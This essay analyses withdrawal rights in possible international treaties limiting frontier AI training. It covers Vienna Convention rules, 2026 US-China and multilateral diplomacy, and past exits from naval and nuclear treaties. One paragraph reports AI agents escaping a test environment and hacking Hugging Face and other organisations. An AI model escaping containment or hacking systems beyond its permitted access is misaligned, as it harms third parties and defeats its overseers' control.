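# Withdrawal rights in international AI treaties and the risks to states outside them

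## What an AI treaty would restrain, and who would stand outside it

In an international AI treaty, states promise one another to limit or supervise the building of advanced AI. No such treaty yet appears to limit the training of the most capable systems, but researchers have drafted agreements that would, and heads of government have begun to ask for international oversight. Like most treaties, such an agreement would bind the states that accept it and would probably let them leave. The rules on leaving, called withdrawal rights, also matter to other states, because an accident with an advanced AI system, or an attack that uses one, could harm people in countries that had no say in the treaty.

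Suppose states A and B, which are home to leading AI companies, agree that neither will permit a training run above a certain size. State C could build comparable systems but refuses to join. Three years later, a new government in B announces that it is leaving the treaty, and when the notice period ends, B's companies resume large training runs. State D has no such companies and no large stock of chips. It is exposed to the risk from C throughout and to the risk from B after B leaves, but it has no vote on what either state does.

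A and B became signatories when their representatives signed the text. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. The state must also ratify the treaty by formally declaring its consent, usually after approval at home. The treaty must then enter into force, meaning that it starts to operate, commonly once a stated number of states have ratified it. From that date A and B are parties, while C and D are non-parties. B becomes a non-party when its withdrawal takes effect. A state that signs but never ratifies is also a non-party.

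The treaty in the example restrains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers (the companies and other bodies that train these systems) are not parties to the treaty, so A and B would have to bind them through domestic law.

A treaty could set a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run may use. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one modern AI chip, would need 10¹¹ seconds to reach it, or about 3,200 years. Ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 116 days. The limit would therefore restrain few states other than those with very large collections of chips. But the amount of computation is only a rough measure of a system's ability. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from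 fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually allows more capable systems, and more states become able to build them.

### Two kinds of non-party

C and D are both non-parties, but only C can build frontier AI. C's refusal to join leaves a source of danger outside the treaty, and the risk to everyone would fall if it joined. D's absence leaves out nothing that the treaty was meant to stop. Joining might give D a seat at meetings, some information and advance warning of a party's withdrawal, but it would not make the systems in B and C any less dangerous. A penalty applied equally to all non-parties would therefore punish D for a risk it does not create.

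D experiences an externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone from a decision they took no part in. D first benefits, because it is safer while A and B keep to the limit and gives up nothing in return. When B withdraws, D loses a protection to which it never had a treaty right, because it was not a party.

The incidents of summer 2026 give some evidence of how real that risk is. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. These breaches show that a developer's loss of control can harm other organisations, though breaches of this size are little evidence about catastrophe. Computer networks give no reason to expect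 the damage to stop at a border. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted international safeguards because the risks cross borders. Some people in the industry fear far worse, including Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade above 10 per cent. Nobody can check such a figure, but the argument about outsiders doesn't depend on it, because even a much smaller chance would be a risk that D never accepted.

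A state like D could become a state like C by buying chips, or by training on chips in someone else's data centre. The second route would not require a large data centre on its own soil. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported that Washington tightened its limits on remote access in November 2026, which experts said closed a loophole that had given China the use of billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips. China is a builder by any definition, but a state like D could use the same kind of access to become one.

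### Where governments stand in December 2026

There appears to be no binding treaty, in force or open for signature, that limits the training of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is binding but does not limit training. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, would limit it but is a private proposal. Governments are holding talks, plan to set up an alert channel and have issued some non-binding statements.

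The most important talks are between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI, as Gong (2026) reported from a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference in *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold the next exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The official American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China, U.S.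 agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one except for the name of the technology.

Neither account contains a limit on training. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would require using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump immediately ruled out a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he had no wish to open up its technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government that sees its lead this way will count a training limit as a loss, even if it binds its rival equally.

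Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier named runaway autonomous agents, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, as possible topics. Those dangers would reach a state like D, but the exchange of methods and warnings Bessent described leaves each government free to permit whatever training it likes.

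Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese readout, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It records no session of the AI dialogue. The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate round in November. The dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, and the two leaders were next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

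Bessent is the only source for another result of the Shenzhen talks. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and to bar AI from major military action on its own, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xi's public remarks about human control are consistent with it but far less specific. Other states have no text to consult and no notice period to rely on, so either government could drop the agreement without telling anyone.

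The United States objects most strongly to rules made by many states together. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly in September, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours strict limits. In November he told APEC leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A day later he was open to something narrower. He said the United States and China, which he described as the only leading players in the field, could set up safeguards together, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive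 momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told the paper that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

China's public position is nearly the opposite. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025 (Dawn, *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*), and Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of discussing "globally applicable rules and standards" with the United States (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). None of these statements commits China to limiting its own AI training, and much of what Xi offers developing countries concerns access to AI. The United States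 and China govern the developers that an actual limit would have to stop, so a deal between them is still the more plausible route to one, though it would also give every other state the least say.

### The Call for Control and the military AI declaration

Most of the governments that have publicly asked for international oversight are not the ones that would have to impose the restraints. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement whose official text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. That may explain why press counts differ. For instance, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries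 a day later.

The leaders want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Their request to UN member states is more ambitious but cautiously worded. It asks them to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates neither an agency nor a testing regime, and leaves the thresholds unspecified. States do not need to ratify it or withdraw from it.

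The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A missing signature is weak evidence of a state's views. French president Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week, and China says it wants a central role for the UN. But the absence of the United States and China limits what the signatories can do. Norway, for example, can't order an American company to test a model before release. The demand for shared incident reports faces a similar limit. The United States and China agreed a few days later on a channel for alerting each other, but no announced arrangement includes Norway or Kenya in it.

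Many countries had earlier declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI. On 5 February 2026, at a summit on the subject in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, so dislike of the content is only part of the explanation.

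Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because each wants responsible limits but fears holding back while its adversaries don't. The United States had been among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a more modest text at the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. It had taken on no legal obligation, so it could decline the stronger text in 2026 without breaking a commitment or giving notice.

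## How treaty law lets a state refuse, leave or be released

Unlike the states that declined the military AI declaration, a party to a binding AI treaty would need a legal basis for leaving, either in the treaty itself or in the general law of treaties. Most of that law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1980), which states adopted in 1969 and which took effect in 1980. The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so an AI "accord" could be a treaty. The promise on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would fall outside the Convention if the two presidents made it only orally.

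China has joined the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970, but the Senate has never approved it. The State Department nevertheless regards many of its provisions as customary international law, according to the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). Customary rules bind states because of general practice accepted as law, so they would govern an AI treaty between the United States and China, mostly with the same results as the Convention. It is less certain which individual articles are customary law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the articles, said in 1966 that it could not practicably sort them into existing law and new proposals.

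### Signing and ratifying

The Convention does not oblige any state to join a treaty. State C, which builds frontier AI and stays outside the treaty in the earlier example, could join the negotiations, and even sign the text, but still decline to ratify it. If it changed its mind later, it could accede, which means joining in one step without having signed.

Signature does have one legal effect. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. Suppose state A signs a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and, before ratifying, lets a company start a run ten times larger. If the treaty's purpose is only to slow development,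 one extra run may not defeat it. If the purpose is to stop anyone from creating systems above a certain ability, the case against A is much stronger, because ratifying later would not undo the system's creation. A large purchase of chips would be easier to defend, since A could still use them within the limit.

A state can end this duty at any time by announcing that it no longer intends to join. Provisional application has the same weakness. Under Article 25, states can start applying a treaty before it enters into force, which could bring a compute limit into operation months or years earlier. But unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can stop by telling the others that it will not become a party, and the Convention sets no minimum notice.

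### Joining with exemptions

A state can also join a treaty but exempt itself from part of it by making a reservation, a statement made when signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. Article 19 allows this unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Suppose A ratifies the compute limit but exempts military training runs. The exemption looks incompatible with the treaty's purpose, since a military system could be as dangerous as a commercial one. But the Convention gives no court automatic power to decide this, so much depends on how the other parties react. If B stays silent for twelve months, the Convention treats it as having accepted the exemption, and B may then claim the same exemption in its dealings with A. If B objects, the treaty still applies between them unless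 B clearly refuses, but the limit does not cover military runs in their dealings with each other. A's military developers may continue training in either case.

A stricter rule applies when a few states negotiate a treaty and each consents on the understanding that all of them will apply it in full. Every party must then accept a reservation. There is a good argument that this rule would cover a compute limit among a handful of leading AI states, though drafters could avoid the question by prohibiting all reservations.

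A state can make reservations only when it signs or joins a treaty, so they cannot help a party that wants to loosen its commitments later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a workshop paper on how such agreements should end, classes conditions for raising a compute limit as a kind of reservation provision. This stretches the Convention's definition, because a reservation exempts one state from a treaty's terms, and these conditions are themselves terms that all the parties have accepted.

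### What a treaty can do to or for a non-party

The most important rule for outsiders is Article 34, which says that a treaty creates no duties or rights for a "third state", the Convention's term for a non-party, without that state's consent. Even if every other country accepted the compute limit, C would have no duty under the treaty to respect it. C could take on a single obligation without joining, such as reporting its large training runs in exchange for access to chips, but only by accepting it expressly and in writing.

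Rights are easier to create. If A and B intend to give a right to D, the state that cannot build frontier AI, the Convention presumes that D agrees unless D indicates otherwise. A and B could promise every non-party a warning before any withdrawal takes effect, or copies of incident reports. Under Article 37, they could also make such a right impossible to revoke without D's consent. D therefore had no treaty right in the earlier example because the drafters chose not to give it one.

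It is less clear whether D's right would survive B's departure. Article 70, on the effects of leaving, releases a departing state from the treaty in its relations with the other parties and does not mention non-parties. If a right is meant to outlast withdrawal, the treaty should state this explicitly. States would also find some promises much easier to make than others. B could easily grant D a right to be warned, but a permanent right to have B's companies stay below the threshold would give D a veto over B's exit.

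A treaty rule can bind a state outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, a possibility that Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves. But customary law depends on state practice, and a new compute limit would have little.

### Leaving by agreement, or when the treaty is silent

Once a treaty is in force, a party can leave only on grounds found in the treaty or in the Convention. The simplest is the treaty's own withdrawal clause. Article 54 of the Convention also allows withdrawal at any time if all the parties consent, which in a treaty with 30 parties gives each of the other 29 a veto. The parties must first consult any state that has ratified the treaty but for which it is not yet in force, though they have no duty to consult D.

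Withdrawal normally covers the whole treaty, so B could not drop the compute limit and keep its place in the treaty's incident-reporting system unless the text or the other parties allowed it. B could revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal took effect. If the treaty had three or more parties, the others would remain bound to one another after B left, even if fewer remained than the treaty had needed to enter into force. A would then still be bound by a limit that no longer applied to B, and would need its own legal basis for leaving.

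Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no provision on ending or leaving it unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party using either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts, told colleagues that he might have gone "rather far" in admitting an implied right to leave, according to a United Nations record of the debate. He had studied state practice and was somewhat surprised by what it suggested about how long states meant their treaties to last.

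A dispute about dams on the Danube is the best guide to how a court would treat an AI treaty with no withdrawal clause. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power plants. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. The International Court of Justice heard the case only because Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, agreed to submit it. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the court found by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. The text had no termination clause, nothing showed that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, and the treaty set up a lasting joint investment.

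An AI treaty without a withdrawal clause would probably also be read as giving no implied right to leave. Arms control treaties usually contain such clauses, so leaving one out would look deliberate. A compute limit involves no shared dam, though, and a departing state could argue that nobody promises permanent restraint over a technology that changes every few months. Even if that argument succeeded, the state would remain bound for another twelve months.

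### When another party breaks the treaty

If B secretly runs training above the limit, A may have a ground for release under Article 60. The breach must be "material", meaning that B has repudiated the treaty without legal justification or violated a provision essential to its purpose. Exceeding the compute limit would almost certainly qualify, but a late report probably would not.

In a treaty between A and B alone, A could then terminate the treaty or suspend some or all of it. In a larger treaty, the other parties could expel B or end the treaty, but only by unanimous agreement. A could only suspend the treaty if it acted alone. It could suspend it towards every party if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A compute limit fits that description well, since each party holds back on the assumption that the rest do too. While the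 treaty is suspended, A must not obstruct its resumption, and racing to train the most dangerous systems the treaty had covered would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

The Danube judgment limits this ground considerably. Czechoslovakia had been building its alternative system since November 1991, but the International Court of Justice held that the construction was lawful and that Czechoslovakia breached the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992. Hungary's notice in May was therefore premature. By the same reasoning, if an AI treaty limits only training runs, B doesn't breach it by building an enormous data centre, and A would be too early if it left when satellite images showed the building. A treaty that also required states to declare or limit their data centres would give A a ground sooner.

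The judges added that Hungary had damaged its own case by breaking the treaty first, and that violations by both sides did not end the treaty. Two governments that had each violated a treaty's compute limit would likewise still be parties to it. They could agree to end the treaty, but neither could treat it as over just because both had violated it.

### Whether a non-party's progress could release the parties

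C cannot breach a treaty it never joined, so Article 60 does not help parties who fear that C will overtake them. They would have to rely on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke, discussing an agreement with no exit clause, suggests that Article 62 might help them. Finke concedes that qualifying events are hard to predict, but thinks one likely case is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.

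A state can invoke a change of circumstances under Article 62 only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

The requirement that nobody foresaw the change is the hardest for A to meet. Finke's scenario, in which NATO members and China sign, assumes that some outsiders already have a small but real capacity to build frontier AI, and he recommends a withdrawal clause largely because one of them might have a realistic chance of building it. Negotiators who shared his worry would have foreseen the event that he thinks could release their states. A might answer that the negotiators foresaw slow progress in C but not, for instance, a new training method that cut the necessary computation a hundredfold. Hungary made a comparable argument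 about advances in environmental knowledge, and the judges rejected it because those developments were not "completely unforeseen".

A has a better case on the basis of its consent. Hungary failed there because the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough tied to the purpose of a dam project. The lead that A and B have over C is much more closely tied to the purpose of a compute limit, and they might have refused the treaty without that lead. This would be awkward to prove, because the best evidence would be a preamble or negotiating record in which the parties based their consent on the lead, and the same document would suggest that they had thought about losing it.

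A must also show that the change radically transformed the extent of its obligations. A promised to keep training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, and that obligation is the same after C catches up, though keeping it has become more burdensome. Hungary argued that the dams had become less profitable, but the court found that the estimated loss did not radically transform what Hungary had to do. A could reply that a shared restraint has become a one-sided handicap. This argument has some force, since falling behind a hostile state is far worse than a poor return on a power plant, but a court would have to read "extent" as "burden" to accept it.

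A clause for raising the compute limit could weaken A's claim further. The Danube treaty had articles that let the parties adapt the project to new knowledge, and the judges counted them against Hungary. A also could not rely on C's progress if A had caused that progress by breaking the treaty, perhaps by letting its companies ship forbidden chips to C. And A could lose the claim if it carried on as a party for years after it knew what C was doing. If it acted early to avoid this, it would have little more than a forecast as evidence.

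Finke's suggestion therefore probably fails in the situation he describes. It might succeed if the change was central to the bargain and nobody had imagined it, but the judges said that the plea applies only in exceptional cases. The body that runs the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy investment, reads Article 62 the same way in *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. Parties that want to be free to respond to C should write a withdrawal clause, as Finke recommends. A plea of necessity would not replace one. In the Danube case the judges held that necessity can excuse a state from performing a treaty during an emergency, but the treaty survives and the duty to comply returns afterwards.

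A government determined to leave might invoke Article 62 anyway. The Convention would require it to notify the other parties of its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency", which any state afraid of being overtaken would claim. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after twelve months, either side can start conciliation, which produces only non-binding recommendations. The Danube judgment came more than five years after Hungary's notice, and a similar delay would give AI developers time to train several generations of systems. The other parties could meanwhile refuse to recognise the departure, as many states have done with North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke expects reputational damage to be the main restraint where no party can physically stop another from training.

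### What leaving does not undo

Under Article 70, a lawful withdrawal frees a state from performing the treaty only from the date the withdrawal takes effect. If B's companies exceed the compute limit during the notice period, B still breaches the treaty and remains responsible after it leaves. Rights and legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty also survive, unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, if B had paid for a shared monitoring centre, its departure would not by itself cancel the other parties' existing rights in the centre. A well-drafted treaty would specify who keeps the equipment and the inspection records.

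Leaving also has no effect on duties that B owes independently of the treaty, including customary duties towards other states.

A state that leaves a treaty unlawfully is still bound by it and may have to pay compensation. In the Danube case, the court ordered Hungary to compensate Slovakia for abandoning the works, and Slovakia to compensate Hungary for diverting the river. It also told both governments to negotiate in good faith over how to achieve the treaty's aims. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for an unfinished dam, but it would do less about a dangerous AI system that B had already trained and released.

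### Who inside a state decides to leave

The Convention barely addresses which part of a government may withdraw a state from a treaty. A notice signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister needs no further proof of authority. Article 46 lets a state challenge its consent to join a treaty if that consent obviously broke an important rule of the state's own law. The Convention has no matching provision for a withdrawal that breaks domestic law. The other parties could therefore receive a formally correct notice while the departing state's courts and legislature were still disputing the withdrawal.

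The United States has never fully settled this argument. Its constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president ratifies it, but does not mention how treaties end. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing as the sole government of China, and the State Department told Taiwan that it was ending their mutual defence treaty. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Goldwater v. Carter, 444 U.S. 996 (1979)* that a district court sided with Goldwater's group, holding that historical practice required the Senate to take part in ending treaties. An appeals court then ruled for Carter.

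In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment and directed the lower court to dismiss the complaint. It did not decide whether Carter had the power he claimed. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to settle. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the case had come too early, because Congress and the president had not reached an impasse, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Goldwater v. Carter*. Justice William Brennan would have upheld the appeals court's ruling for Carter.

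Members of Congress sued again when George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in *Kucinich v. Bush* a federal judge relied on the 1979 case to dismiss the suit. Howard Wachtel reviewed this area of law a few years later and found almost no controlling precedent on whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress. The uncertainty favours the president, who can send the notice of withdrawal while opponents look for a court willing to hear them.

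When the Senate consents to an AI treaty, it could require its approval for any future withdrawal. If a president ignored that condition and Congress formally objected, they would reach the kind of impasse that Justice Powell found missing in Goldwater v. Carter in 1979. A court might still treat the dispute as a political question and decline to decide it. The treaty's notice period would keep running during the lawsuit, and the other parties would have to prepare for an American exit without knowing whether American law allowed it.

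## What past withdrawals did to the treaties and to other states

Court cases over withdrawal are rare, but withdrawal itself is fairly common. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found 1,547 departures from multilateral treaties (those with more than two parties) between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days, although most scholars had assumed that departures were extraordinary.

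Helfer compiled the list from the records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization and other bodies that track treaties. He counted a departure only if he could establish which state had left, the year of the treaty, the year of the notice and the year it took effect. He left out two-party treaties, treaties with no express exit clause, and notices that a state cancelled before they took effect.

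Many of the 1,547 departures were administrative rather than the result of disputes. Foreign ministries made some of them to clear out defunct agreements, and others happened automatically when a state ratified a newer treaty on the same subject. Departures also seem to be concentrated in a few treaties. States concluded 5,416 multilateral treaties after 1945, and by the end of 2004 only 191 of them, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a party. Helfer infers that a few treaties turned out badly for many of their members. This is probably right, though the two counts don't cover quite the same treaties, because the 1,547 departures include some from treaties dating back as far as 1900.

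Older treaties are more likely to have lost a party. Of those concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one, and the share falls steadily for later treaties. Helfer suggests that treaties may have an average "shelf life". The pattern must be partly because older treaties have had more time to lose parties. But a compute limit could go out of date much sooner than most treaties, because training methods change quickly.

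Most treaties let their parties leave. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) examined a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of them. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, no end date and no escape clause (a provision that lets a state set aside an obligation while remaining a party).

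Notice periods for withdrawal vary. The Vienna Convention's twelve months is only a default, and *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from it. Finke proposes four months for an AI treaty and compares this with the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements give the remaining parties longer to prepare.

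A state that leaves a treaty loses some later cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examined 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty, and compared how often members and non-members ratified other agreements with that state before and after. Members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer over the next seven years. Non-members showed no similar change, which suggests that a non-party like D would not penalise the departing state. The effect was larger for prominent departures, and it spread to other subjects only when the treaty concerned security or economics, so leaving an AI treaty would probably reduce later agreements by more than the average. But the loss of a modest share of future agreements is unlikely to deter a government that expects a decisive lead in AI.

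Helfer's data include almost none of the departures that matter most for an AI treaty. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty before his period begins. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had only two parties, and North Korea cancelled its first notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The American exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the European exits from the Ottawa landmine convention came after 2004. The treaties' terms and the dates of the notices are as follows.

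| State and treaty | Notice required | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| North Korea, NPT (first notice) | Three months | 12 March 1993 | Suspended 11 June 1993 |
| North Korea, NPT (second notice) | Three months | 10 January 2003 | Disputed |
| United States, ABM Treaty | Six months | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
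| United States, INF Treaty | Six months | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa convention | Six months | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, Ottawa convention | Six months | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland, Ottawa convention | Six months | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### Leaving to build what the treaty forbids

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest historical equivalent of a compute threshold, because it set numerical limits on future weapons. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan resented its smaller share and wanted the same ceiling for everyone.

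The Washington treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and Article XXIII let any one party end it for all five, then or later, by giving two years' notice. A treaty usually outlives a withdrawal, but drafters can provide otherwise. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) gives the example of a convention on women's political rights, which ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties. Under the Washington treaty a single withdrawal was enough, so Japan's notice also released its rivals.

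Japan then walked out of talks on a replacement. In November 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly double the old limit. The United States, Britain and France had agreed on a looser treaty in 1936. When Japan would not tell them what it was building, they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

All the former parties paid for larger fleets. The Netherlands had never been a party, but it ruled what is now Indonesia, well within reach of Japan's navy, and Japan invaded in 1942. The end of the naval limits did not cause that invasion by itself, since Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, while the limits were still in force. But the Dutch had no say in whether the limits continued, roughly like state D in the AI example.

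Other states had time to respond to the naval withdrawal, because the two years' notice came first and Yamato then took four years to build. An AI treaty would give them much less time. Suppose B owns 100,000 modern chips, which it lawfully uses to run existing AI systems. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, B could use those chips to complete a training run ten times the 10²⁶ limit in about 116 days, without building anything new.

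What B learned would also spread more easily than a warship design. A rival that stole Yamato's plans would still have needed a shipyard, a great deal of steel and several years to build the ship. A thief who copies an AI system's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished system and can run it on far less hardware than the training took. B's withdrawal could therefore allow states and groups to obtain a dangerous system that they could never have trained.

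Negotiators could ask for two years' notice again, but the leading states would probably refuse. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A government that wanted to leave because it was losing such a lead would have to wait more than three times the length of the lead.

Finke also counts the Washington treaty as a relative success, and partly for that reason would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. The treaty is an awkward precedent for this, since it let any party end it for everyone after 1936. (His appendix puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than thirteen years after the signing.) Until then, the parties could not leave, though they could suspend their obligations in wartime. This committed them for about fourteen years, and they agreed to hold a conference after eight to consider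 technical developments. An AI treaty could copy both the fixed term and the review conference, though with much shorter periods.

North Korea also left a treaty that barred it from acquiring a weapon, but it was caught breaking the rules first. It had joined the NPT in 1985 as a state without nuclear weapons. Early in 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects such states, asked to visit two more sites because its measurements did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea responded by giving notice that it would withdraw, citing the agency's demand and a military exercise by the United States and South Korea.

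Article X of the NPT, its supreme-interests clause, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. Finke's appendix incorrectly lists this period as six months. In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, Joyner describes withdrawal as a right that any party can exercise unilaterally.

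North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. The following year the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its existing reactors. Helfer's 2005 article describes a much milder case of the same tactic, in which the United States gave notice that it would leave a convention on air travel, got the liability rules it wanted, and cancelled the notice. A party to an AI treaty could likewise give notice to bargain for a higher compute limit.

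The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. Many parties have never accepted this argument. An AI treaty could prevent such a dispute with one sentence requiring a state that cancels or suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

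North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The NPT survived, and Finke found no other party that had used the treaty's exit clause. North Korea's withdrawal harmed South Korea and Japan most. Both remain in the treaty, so they are within range of North Korea's weapons but still bound not to build their own.

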